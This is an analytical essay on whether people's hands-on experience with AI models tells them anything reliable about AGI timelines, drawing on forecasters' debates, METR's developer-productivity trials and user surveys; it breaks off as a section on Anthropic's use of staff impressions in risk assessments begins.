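Ruthenis makes a similar complaint about reports of scientific discoveries by AI. In one case, he says, the scientists chose a problem because they already knew it would yield an easy result, and then picked the correct hypothesis from those the model offered. He puts the choice of problem at "like 90% of the work".

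In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) found that skilled users saw more failures than beginners, whereas this objection predicts that experienced users will see few. They sampled about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations held between May 2023 and July 2025, and had AI models label the user's skill, the difficulty of the task and any failures. The most skilled users' tasks averaged 3.1 on a five-point scale of difficulty, and the least skilled users' averaged 1.5. Something went wrong in 64% of the skilled users' conversations and in 24% of the beginners'. Of the skilled users' failures, 59% were visible in the conversation, compared with 12% for beginners, whose failed conversations usually looked successful.

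On these figures, beginners are most likely to overrate a model because they miss its mistakes. But the labels may exaggerate the difference between beginners and skilled users. The labelling models rated skill partly by whether users questioned and refined the answers, so objecting to an error could both raise a user's skill rating and make the error visible. Also, none of the models in these conversations was newer than GPT-4.1-mini.

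Users who take on harder work with each release can also miss real progress. An engineer whose agent failed a third of her tasks last year and fails a third of much harder tasks now may feel that little has changed.

Memory probably also distorts impressions. Ball wanted to post in his company's chat about moments of disbelief, and few people would bother to report an agent doing a routine job adequately. If people also remember striking successes best, they will overrate the model. They may remember striking failures just as well, and the survey by Vafa and colleagues suggests that people revise their views more readily after a wrong answer than after a right one. Willison's habit of keeping failed tasks and trying them on later models partly remedies both problems. It doesn't rely on memory, and because the tasks stay the same, it gives a fairer picture of change than day-to-day use does.

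### Seeing a mind in the conversation

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. Some users responded as though it understood them, a reaction now called the ELIZA effect. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes the general pattern, in which people who watch a machine handle logic and language credit it with many other faculties.

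In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, publicly claimed that LaMDA, a conversational model he had been testing, was sentient. Google rejected the claim and later fired him. His case shows that technical training and long conversations with a model don't prevent people from drawing such conclusions. *Position* (2024), a critique of claims about AGI, argues that the pressure to see human qualities in AI affects experts as well as laypeople. That pressure has probably grown since ELIZA. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), conversational agents now write so fluently that people find it "increasingly hard to resist" treating them as human.

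But Lemoine's claim was about sentience, not the kind of ability that defines AGI. An engineer can believe that an agent has no inner life and that it will be able to do her job by 2028. The ELIZA effect matters for timelines only if a model's conversation leads people to credit it with general understanding that its work doesn't show. They would then overestimate its ability, but the effect is less likely to distort their comparisons between recent versions, since all of them write fluently.

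### Employees' incentives

Many employees of AI companies own shares that are worth more if investors expect rapid progress, and it would be hard to stay at a company after deciding that its main goal was decades away. Ruthenis argues that the companies have to maintain excitement to pay for computing power, and that they sound sincere because they believe their own publicity. He doesn't show how far this affects individual employees. The belief can also come before the stake, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to join a company trying to build it. Working at such a company doesn't guarantee an early forecast, as Erdil's median of 2040 shows. Incentives could distort employees' views of both level and change, perhaps especially change, since they have most to gain from the idea that their company's newest model is a large step forward.

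### People who don't use the models

The best reply to these objections is that people who avoid the models make these errors too. Nearly everyone with an opinion about AI has some impression of it, perhaps from a free chatbot they tried a year ago or a screenshot of a silly mistake. Ball and Crawshaw both describe sceptics who judge agents by cheap models or a small usage allowance. People with so few observations have to generalise even further than heavy users do.

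The same psychology can also produce underestimates. Dreyfuss and Raux showed current and expecting parents real conversations in which a parenting chatbot had given a useless answer. Some of the answers were mistakes that a reasonable person might make, and others were strange. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install one would be a reasonable mistake, while advice on baby food would be a strange one. After seeing the strange errors, 39% of participants chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen the reasonable ones. Yet parents had rated a large majority of the chatbot's answers as highly useful. A sceptic who knows AI mostly from its oddest failures may likewise underestimate it.

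*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this error using cognitive science's distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs because the wording confused her, and a model may likewise fail because of a prompt's format. Anthropocentric bias means dismissing an ability because a model doesn't show it in a recognisably human way, or holding models to standards that people wouldn't meet either.

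Relying on benchmarks doesn't fully solve the problem. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a test designed for people is valid for models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do. If someone who has never used a model concludes from its exam results that it understands a subject, they are making much the same inference as the participants in the generalisation survey.

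Sceptics can be prone to wishful thinking too. A commenter on Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* replied that more people desperately want language models to be a smaller deal than they are. The commenter wrote that when the models first appeared, people in mainstream circles dismissed them for making the reasoning mistakes of a three-year-old, while readers of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, were amazed that a machine could already reason well enough to make those mistakes. Ruthenis admits to nagging doubts that he might be fooling himself.

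People who rarely try the models are especially likely to misjudge how fast they are improving. Someone who tried a chatbot two years ago and now tries a current model sees two years of improvement at once, and may conclude that AI has suddenly jumped ahead when it has been improving all along.

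## The case that experience tells us about current systems but little about dates

Suppose a user avoids all of these errors and knows exactly what the newest model does well, where it fails and how it differs from the version it replaced. Someone who takes a middle position on hands-on experience would believe everything she says about the model but give her no special authority on when AGI will arrive. To predict the date, she also needs to know how fast AI will improve and which obstacles remain. Using the model tells her something about the pace but very little about the obstacles.

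### From present ability to a date

A simple forecast shows how much each step matters. Suppose that a model's ability is the length of the longest task it can reliably complete, counted in human working time, and that this length doubles at a steady pace:

time to AGI = doubling time × log₂(task length AGI requires ÷ task length today) + delay from obstacles outside the trend

If today's models can do one-day tasks, and AGI requires doing tasks that take a working year of about 250 days, the length of tasks AI can do must double roughly eight more times. That would take 32 months at one doubling every four months, or 56 months at one every seven.

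If other people have underrated the models and the user knows that they can do two-day tasks, her knowledge removes one doubling, which brings AGI forward by four to seven months. Uncertainty about the pace of doubling makes a difference of two years. Impressions can also change a forecaster's idea of what AGI requires. Kokotajlo, for example, cut a required task length from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, that cut brings AGI forward by about six months.

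The delay from obstacles could range from nothing to decades, and users rarely see what determines its length. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel pointed out that the computing power used to train frontier models had been growing more than fourfold a year. He argued that this could not continue beyond 2030 because of limits on chips, electricity and the share of the economy that training could absorb. Working with a chatbot cannot show whether he is right about chips. If AGI has not arrived by 2030, he expects its chance of arriving in any later year to be much lower.

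Some definitions of advanced AI add obstacles that have even less to do with programming. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss AI that could keep itself going if every human died. Cotra thinks it is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never exist. They argue about humanoid robots and profit incentives, among other things, and an engineer who directs coding agents all day learns almost nothing about either.

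### Which guesses get feedback

Guesses about the next release meet Kahneman and Klein's demand for quick feedback, but guesses about AGI don't. A user who expects the next model to handle a certain kind of bug will know within months whether it does. Patel's essay contains two forecasts that can be tested in a similar way over a longer period, and one will soon look worse than the other. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him to expect agents by the end of 2026 that could use a computer reliably enough to do someone's taxes from start to finish. Patel gave even odds of that by 2028.

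People can learn from such tests. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own and others' forecasts against 18 months of progress. In August 2025 he had estimated that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He traced his early errors partly to hedging between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, and partly to misreading small gains on low scores. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and he says his forecasts then improved.

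Someone who forecasts AGI by 2035 does not get the kind of feedback that comes from predicting the next model. The only AGI forecasts that have clearly failed are those whose dates have passed, and all of them were too early. Someone whose forecast is too late will not find out until AGI arrives. A person could therefore hold a badly mistaken timeline for ten years while getting steadily better at predicting the next model.

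Success with near-term forecasts is some evidence of good judgment, but it may not carry over to AGI timelines. Todd found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did. A forecaster who predicts every benchmark result correctly could still be wrong about when AGI will arrive if benchmarks leave out the hardest part of real work. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. He describes some unusual attempts to measure it, including a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

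### Patel's hundred hours

Heavy use can push people towards later dates. By June 2025 Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small tools for producing his podcast, and he wrote that the effort had lengthened his timelines. He wanted models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips worth posting and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten, even though these tasks were short, self-contained and text-only, and should have suited language models perfectly.

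The low score bothered him less than the model's failure to improve with practice. He could rewrite his instructions, but the model never learned his taste as his human editors had, by noticing small things. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. Models sometimes learned within a session. After he rewrote several paragraphs of an essay himself, their suggestions for the next paragraph became good, but they lost everything they had learned when the session ended.

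Patel learned from hands-on experience that current models lack what researchers call continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job. But he could not learn from that experience how long the obstacle would last. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. His argument, which did not require any experience with the models, was that seven years is a long time in AI, since OpenAI had only just released GPT-1 seven years earlier.

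Two replies to the essay show that the diagnosis and the date are only loosely connected. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed much of the diagnosis. He thought some extra training would probably fix Patel's podcasting problems, but nobody had yet turned this into an easy product. In software engineering, he wrote, agents usually failed because they were confused or bad at acting on their own, and seldom because they couldn't learn on the job. Yet his median estimate for when AI would radically change the world was also around 2032.

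The other reply came from someone who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and the reply's content suggests it was Kokotajlo. He said he basically agreed with Patel but expected continual learning by the end of 2028. He argued that once AI could code better than any human, research would speed up so much that an advance people intuitively expected in 2032 would come within the year.

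Patel's own experience was also mixed. In the same essay, he called it "a wild experience" to give Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a vague description and get a working application ten minutes later. He thought some people were too pessimistic because they had not tried the best models in the fields they knew best.

By late 2026 he had moved to forecasting expert-level AI in every field by 2030, which Jim disputed. That is a stronger claim than the one he had dated to 2032. He based it on his argument about AI research, although his old complaint about the models still stood.

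### Karpathy's reversal

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, seems at first to have made a much sharper turn. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he said that AGI was about a decade away. He described his timeline as five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions (Fortune, 2025). He also said of AI agents, "They just don't work." Two months later he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" (Business Today, 2025).

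The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports that in November Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left the rest to agents. In December the proportions reversed, which he called the biggest change to his work in roughly two decades of programming. He thought agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". In a later post, which Willison reproduced, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December".

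Part of the contrast comes from what Karpathy meant by an agent. In the interview, as Willison (2025) noticed, he was thinking of something like an employee or an intern, which is a much higher standard than a useful coding tool. The faults he listed in October included the lack of a working memory and unreliable use of computers, and an agent could become excellent at programming without overcoming either. Even after he changed his mind, he warned that agents build on wrong assumptions without checking them, fail to ask for clarification, and need watching "like a hawk".

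He had clearly changed his mind about current coding agents, but these posts don't show whether he had changed his mind about AGI, because none of them gives a new date. In October 2026, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, he wrote that most professionals still saw only a modest benefit while a "small sliver" felt "the vertigo of the curve going vertical", but that post doesn't give a new date either.

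He can consistently keep the ten-year figure if he thinks the obstacles he named in October still stand. But he did not foresee in October how he would be working in December, which gives him some reason to trust his ten-year forecasts less. He might have misjudged programming alone or the pace of AI in general, and his change of working habits does not show which.

### Errors in everyday use

Everyday failures have also persuaded some people that AGI is far off. In April 2025 an author on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, predicted that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030. One reason was that casual use of language models turned up major errors in simple thinking, such as failing to see that an event in 2025 could not have caused one in 2024.

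An error like that is good evidence that the model lacks something a reliable worker needs. It is weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2030, because people would probably have met such errors in April 2025 whether AGI was five years away or fifty. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. The example also concerned models that developers have since replaced several times. By early 2026, Karpathy was complaining that agents made subtle conceptual mistakes, rather than the simple syntax errors they had made before.

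An error that persisted through release after release, despite serious attempts to fix it, would be much better evidence for a long timeline. Patel's complaint about learning on the job describes this kind of error, so it is more informative than a list of silly answers.

### What unreliable assistants show

Cotra and Kokotajlo argued more carefully about what everyday failures show, around the start of 2025, in the comments on *AI Timelines*, a dialogue they had written with Ege Erdil in late 2023. At the time of the dialogue, Cotra worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Kokotajlo at OpenAI and Erdil at the research group Epoch. In it, they estimated how long it would take for AI to be able to do 99% of the jobs that people can do entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was four years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

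In the comments, Cotra wrote that her timelines had become much shorter, although she still did not use AI regularly in her work. She had learned from benchmarks, some of which she had helped to fund, that agents had improved almost twice as fast as she had expected at tasks lasting a few hours.

She also said that she now deferred heavily on timelines to Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood, who understood the theoretical arguments as well as she did and had much more hands-on experience. She assumed that AI company employees had the most experience but thought they reasoned less rigorously about the arguments, and some had predicted that AGI would arrive between 2020 and 2025.

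Another commenter doubted that company staff had the most relevant experience, because most of them were not trying to get as much work as possible out of current systems or to understand how useful those systems were becoming. The commenter thought an outsider who ran agents every day could know more about them than most staff did, and that only the minority of staff who worked on agents with unreleased models were ahead. Cotra agreed and said she had been surprised at how little interest the companies took in agents.

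This objection has lost force since then, because METR found that Anthropic's staff relied heavily on unreleased models in 2026. A job at an AI company is still weak evidence of what a particular employee has seen. The experts Cotra trusted also do not simply share the companies' dates. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true, after making the definition more precise.

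Cotra and Kokotajlo then disagreed about AI assistants. Cotra had expected to have one by 2024 that could book flights, make restaurant reservations and do simple shopping, but agents were still useless to her. She took this as some evidence for longer timelines. She wrote that her timelines would have been the same as Kokotajlo's if she had got both the assistant and the unexpectedly fast benchmark progress.

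Kokotajlo replied that her experience did not contradict anything he had claimed. He had never said AI was already reliable. Even in 2021 he had thought widely useful assistants would appear only a year or two before superintelligence, so he had not expected them in 2024.

Some invented numbers show why the same fact could matter to one of them and hardly at all to the other. Suppose someone starts with even odds of superintelligence by 2027. If she thinks good assistants had a 50% chance of appearing by 2024 on that timeline and a 20% chance otherwise, their absence has a likelihood ratio of 50/80, or about 0.6, and lowers her probability to about 38%. If she instead puts those chances at 5% and 3%, the ratio is 95/97 and her probability barely changes.

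The disagreement was therefore about how AI develops. Cotra said most people expect a technology to become slightly useful to them, then more useful, long before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. She had largely accepted the argument that AI might not follow that path, but she sympathised with people who felt "gaslit" when told to ignore their own experience.

The EA Forum author made a stronger objection to theories like Kokotajlo's. If AI can be weak now and superhuman within five years, the theory fits almost any level of present performance, and people could have argued the same way before ChatGPT existed. The objection fails against Kokotajlo because he did not treat every failure as irrelevant. He had said roughly when assistants should start to work, and he expected that by the end of 2025 AI would be writing machine-learning papers, though mostly buggy and unimportant ones. On his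 view, the uselessness of assistants in 2024 was weak evidence against his timeline, but it would become much stronger evidence if it lasted until just before his predicted date.

### Experience across several generations

A heavy user can fairly reply that she has watched many models replace one another, and that the pace of progress can shift a forecast by years. Heavy users do notice real changes. Karpathy dated his change to December 2025. A commenter returning to *AI Timelines* in 2026 independently placed a similar change in the last quarter of 2025, after becoming comfortable letting AI write code without reviewing all of it.

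Usefulness can jump while the underlying ability improves steadily. Suppose an agent must get 20 steps right to finish a job, and each release halves its chance of an error at each step, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%. It will finish 12% of jobs, then 36%, 60% and 78%. A user who delegates work only when success is more likely than failure will find agents useless until the third release. She may then conclude that progress has accelerated, although the error rate halved each time. After the fourth release, which adds fewer percentage points than the third, she may conclude that progress has slowed.

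She could avoid this mistake by recording failures at each step. The records would give her a reasonable estimate of the past pace, though only for her own kind of work. To get a date, she would still have to decide whether that pace will hold. Kokotajlo and Patel could agree about every model released so far and still disagree about this. Kokotajlo expected the pace to rise steeply once AI took over AI research, while Patel expected it to fall after 2030 if the growth in computing power ran out.

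The participants in *AI Timelines* tried to deal with this problem in advance. Kokotajlo described a series of stages leading to superintelligence, and each participant said how much their forecasts would change if a given stage were reached. At the fourth stage, millions of people would treat AI as a co-worker and assistant, and researchers at the leading companies would be about twice as productive. If they saw this happen, Kokotajlo would give a 90% chance of superintelligent AGI soon afterwards, Cotra 75% and Erdil 30%.

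In 2026 Kokotajlo judged that the world had roughly reached this stage, a few months late. The commenter who had stopped reviewing code thought it was not quite there. That commenter estimated that events were taking about 1.7 times as long as in the scenario, which would put the fourth stage at the end of 2026. If the same factor held to the last stage, superintelligence would arrive in about mid-2028. Someone else said the description fitted programmers but not their own job, where they still used AI mostly as a chatbot.

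Another commenter thought all three participants were now less confident than they had said they would be. Erdil agreed that this was true of him. He could no longer remember how he had interpreted the fourth stage, but he did not believe there was a 30% chance of superintelligent AGI in the next few years, so he must have imagined something more impressive. He put progress since 2023 at around the 75th to 80th percentile of what he had then thought possible, and said only progress above the 90th would have justified raising his estimate to 30%.

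## How users' impressions compare with measured results

Whether a heavy user correctly judges what AI does for her today is a separate question from whether she has special insight into 2035. Researchers can test one such judgment by asking people how much faster AI makes them, then timing their work with and without it. The gain in a person's speed or output from using AI is usually called uplift.

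### METR's trial of early 2025

METR ran the best-known check of this kind between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had five years' experience of their own project, and the projects had more than a million lines of code each.

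Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use generative AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. They recorded their screens and reported how long they spent on each task, including time on any changes a reviewer asked for.

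The coin flip matters because developers who chose for themselves would give AI the tasks that suit it. A comparison of tasks done with and without AI would then partly measure the difference between the tasks. Listing the tasks before the flip also matters, because developers with AI may write longer code or split their work into more pieces, which can raise a count of lines or finished pieces even if they get no more done.

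The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR measured the effect as:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. In fact the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. For a task that takes 100 minutes by hand, that means they expected to need 76 minutes with AI, believed afterwards that they had needed 80, and really needed 119. (The plain ratio of average times gives an even larger slowdown of 34%, but the coin had by chance assigned slightly harder tasks to AI, and METR adjusted for that using the developers' own forecasts.)

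The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. But they misjudged how AI changed those times. One likely reason is that they never saw the same task done both with and without AI. A developer soon finds out whether her code works, but when a task takes her 119 minutes with AI, she doesn't find out that it would have taken 100 without it.

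METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, some of them from frontier AI companies, to predict the trial's result from a description of it. On average, the economists expected AI to cut the developers' time by 39% and the machine-learning experts expected a 38% cut, so both groups were further off than the developers themselves.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large and complicated. The models lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as why an odd line of code was needed for compatibility with older versions. The models were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions they got in Cursor, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem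 with AI before discarding the result and doing it by hand. The fifth explanation is that developers overestimated how much AI was helping them. They didn't have to use AI on the tasks where METR allowed it, so they could have stopped if they had noticed that it was slowing them down.

Sixteen people working on mature projects are a narrow sample. METR warned that AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and estimated that even some of the sixteen developers had become faster. People who relied heavily on AI may also have been less willing to join a study that would stop them from using it half the time.

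Only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before, but most had tens to hundreds of hours' experience with language models, well beyond the ten hours that Mollick thought enough. METR found no clear sign that they got faster over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, though it could not rule out that much longer practice would have helped. The trial therefore shows that moderately experienced users can get even the direction of the effect wrong. It is weaker evidence about someone like Ball, who directs agents all day.

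### Why the strongest believers are the hardest to test

METR tried to repeat the measurement with better tools in a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and used the same coin flip. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers came from the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

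METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time by 18% for the ten who returned, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

METR thought the true time savings were probably larger, because developers had begun to keep some of their work out of the experiment. Between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. A growing share of developers also refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, though METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably contributed.

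An experiment will underestimate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has 20 tasks that would each take the same time by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on ten of them and 60% on the other ten, an average of 35%. If she withholds five of the tasks with the larger saving, the measured average will be about 27%. If she withholds all ten, it will be 10%.

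The example assumes that she knows which tasks AI helps with most. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that, and the data from the second allow a partial check. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) looked separately at tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour. AI cut the time on those tasks by an estimated 12%, compared with 5% on the rest and 6% overall. The developers' forecasts were therefore somewhat informative, but the difference was modest. TFD also estimated a 25% saving for the developer who gained the most, and raised the overall estimate to 20% after a rough adjustment for the missing tasks and people. TFD deliberately chose values that lean towards large effects and gave no intervals, and nobody can tell from the submitted tasks how much time AI would have saved on the ones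 developers held back.

Agents had also made working time harder to measure. Some developers did unrelated work while an agent ran and found it difficult to say how long either task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

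An experiment like this needs people who will work without AI, and the more someone believes AI helps, the less likely they are to agree, whether or not they are right. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. People may also like AI because it makes work less tiring, so their reluctance to give it up doesn't prove that it saves a lot of time. In the first trial, some developers said that using AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor afterwards, even though AI had slowed the group down.

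The two experiments give some support to users' impressions of change. Heavy users said that agents improved a great deal in late 2025, and the estimate for METR's returning developers moved from 19% slower to 18% faster. However, the intervals overlap, and only ten of the original 16 developers took part again.

METR has since tried a design that lets everyone keep AI, so believers in AI have much less reason to refuse to take part. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covers a single task and can't show how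 either model compares with having no AI, but it measures the kind of difference that users claim to feel when a new model comes out.

### Speed and value

Surveys can include people who won't work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, and published the results in May. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. The median answers to three questions about the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

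Speed means how much longer the same tasks would take without AI. Value means what the respondent, their team or their managers would consider worth having. In one question about value, METR asked respondents how many copies of themselves, working without AI, an employer would need to hire to replace them.

The two measures come apart when AI changes what people choose to do. Take a researcher who spends a tenth of her week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and who gets no help from AI with anything else:

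speed uplift = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

Someone who spends a week building a website with AI can truthfully say that the work would have taken 3.9 weeks without AI. But if hardly anyone needed the website, and she built it only because AI made it so quick to build, the value of her work has hardly risen. Value can also rise by more than speed if AI makes possible important work that she could not otherwise have done. METR expected speed figures to overstate value on the whole, and was surprised that the gap between the speed and value answers wasn't larger.

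Studies of software companies suggest that a real gain in coding speed can produce little of value. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describes work by the Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who found that developers using AI produced 30% more lines of code but no statistically significant rise in completed software. The average review time rose from about 7 days to 10.5, so the extra code was waiting for people to check it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports a similar gap between the code developers write and the software they release. A developer at such a company could be right that she writes code faster but wrong to infer that her company is getting more done.

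Anthropic employees estimated their own gain at about 12 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, because the employees had put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

Self-reports of time saved can also leave out the downsides of using AI. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers who use coding agents, respondents reported saving a median of nine hours in the past week. The question covered only time that their own tool had saved or lost them, so the answers leave out fatigue and the hours spent dealing with material that colleagues had produced with AI. Of the technical workers who used agents, 31% said that agents had increased their mental load and 51% said the reverse, and those answers had almost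 no correlation with the number of hours saved.

### Checking the survey answers

METR could not directly test whether its survey respondents were right, but it looked for signs. Their median estimate of the value gain from AI was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's first trial was under way in March 2025, and its participants believed in a similar gain. They thought AI was cutting their time by 20%, which would make them 1.25 times as fast, when it was slowing them down. The survey covered different people doing different work, so its respondents were not necessarily wrong too. Still, the only study METR knew of that had compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure was its own trial of 16 developers.

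METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group, and METR offered four possible explanations. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made its staff's answers more accurate, or staff may have given the trial too much weight. Their work may differ from other people's, or they may have less freedom to switch to the tasks where AI adds most value. METR leaned weakly towards the first explanation.

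According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected the substantial acceleration it later found at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A company's rate of progress differs from the value of one employee's work, but these cases hint that people who know the evidence that users exaggerate AI's benefits can still guess too low.

METR also looked closely at the seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains, or at least that the enormous extra value was not visible from outside. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions did not match its own sense of what agents could do. A fifth did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR thought the gain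 was more in speed or quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two.

This check covered the most extreme answers in the survey, and METR admits that it left much room for the researchers' own bias. It provides little evidence about the typical respondent, who claimed a gain of 1.4 or 2 times. The sample is also far from random, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply.

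### Judging one's own performance

If people misjudge how much time AI saves them, they might also misjudge how well they do with its help. "AI makes you smarter but none the wiser", an experiment summarised in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), tested this in two groups, of 246 and 452 people. Participants scored about three points higher on 20 logic problems with AI, but they overestimated their own performance by about four points.

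Other experiments do not show the same overconfidence. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how many questions they would get right on a six-question test. People in the group without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions, and those who had an AI assistant but no other help underestimated theirs by 0.53. The differences between the experiment's five groups were small enough to be due to chance.

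People have also underestimated the time AI saves. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng and colleagues asked programmers to build a simple web server as quickly as they could, some of them with GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant. Those with Copilot were 56% faster. But they estimated the gain at only about 35% on average, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

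The Copilot programmers did a small, self-contained job from scratch, while METR's developers made careful changes to huge projects they knew well. The first group underestimated how much AI helped and the second overestimated it, but their guesses were not far apart. Perhaps people have a general idea of how helpful AI is, somewhere between a fifth and a third, and adjust it too little for the job in front of them. Two trials are too few to establish that, but they do show that no fixed correction, such as subtracting 40 percentage points from every claim, will make self-reports accurate.

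### Saving time and doing the work

A developer who uses AI can observe how long a task took, but not how long it would have taken without AI or whether she would have done the same work in the same way, so she can't know how much time AI saved her. She can more easily find out whether a model can fix a certain bug, because she only needs to let it try and examine the result.

In METR's first trial, Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a correct solution to tasks from several of the projects studied. But it usually left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A developer who concluded that the models could do a surprising amount of her job would have been right, even though using them had made her slower.

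The median researcher surveyed for OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep coding agents for three months. When a separate question asked about giving up staff instead, the median answer was 40%. Yet by OpenAI's estimate, agents working alone succeeded at only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The two findings are compatible, because an agent that fails half the time can be very useful if its failures are quick to spot. But nobody could work out the success rate from the survey answers. Success also varied widely by task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

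The trials that measured time saved therefore don't show that heavy users misjudge what models can do. To test that, a researcher would have to ask them to predict which tasks an agent will complete unaided, and then score their answers.

The errors about time matter more for some methods of forecasting timelines than for others. Kokotajlo's fourth stage, for instance, requires researchers at the leading companies to be about twice as productive. If forecasters ask those researchers how productive they feel to decide whether the world has reached that stage, they rely on the same kind of judgment that METR's developers got wrong. A forecast based on the tasks agents can complete alone does not depend on that judgment.

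## Anthropic's use of staff impressions in its risk assessments

Since late 2025, Anthropic has asked its staff what its models can do and how much the models speed up their work, and has used the answers to judge how dangerous the models are. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, names abilities that call for extra precautions. One is the ability to automate AI research, because a model with it could speed up the development of better AI. With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, capabilities and risks, in which it states whether the model has this ability.

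### Why the tests stopped being enough

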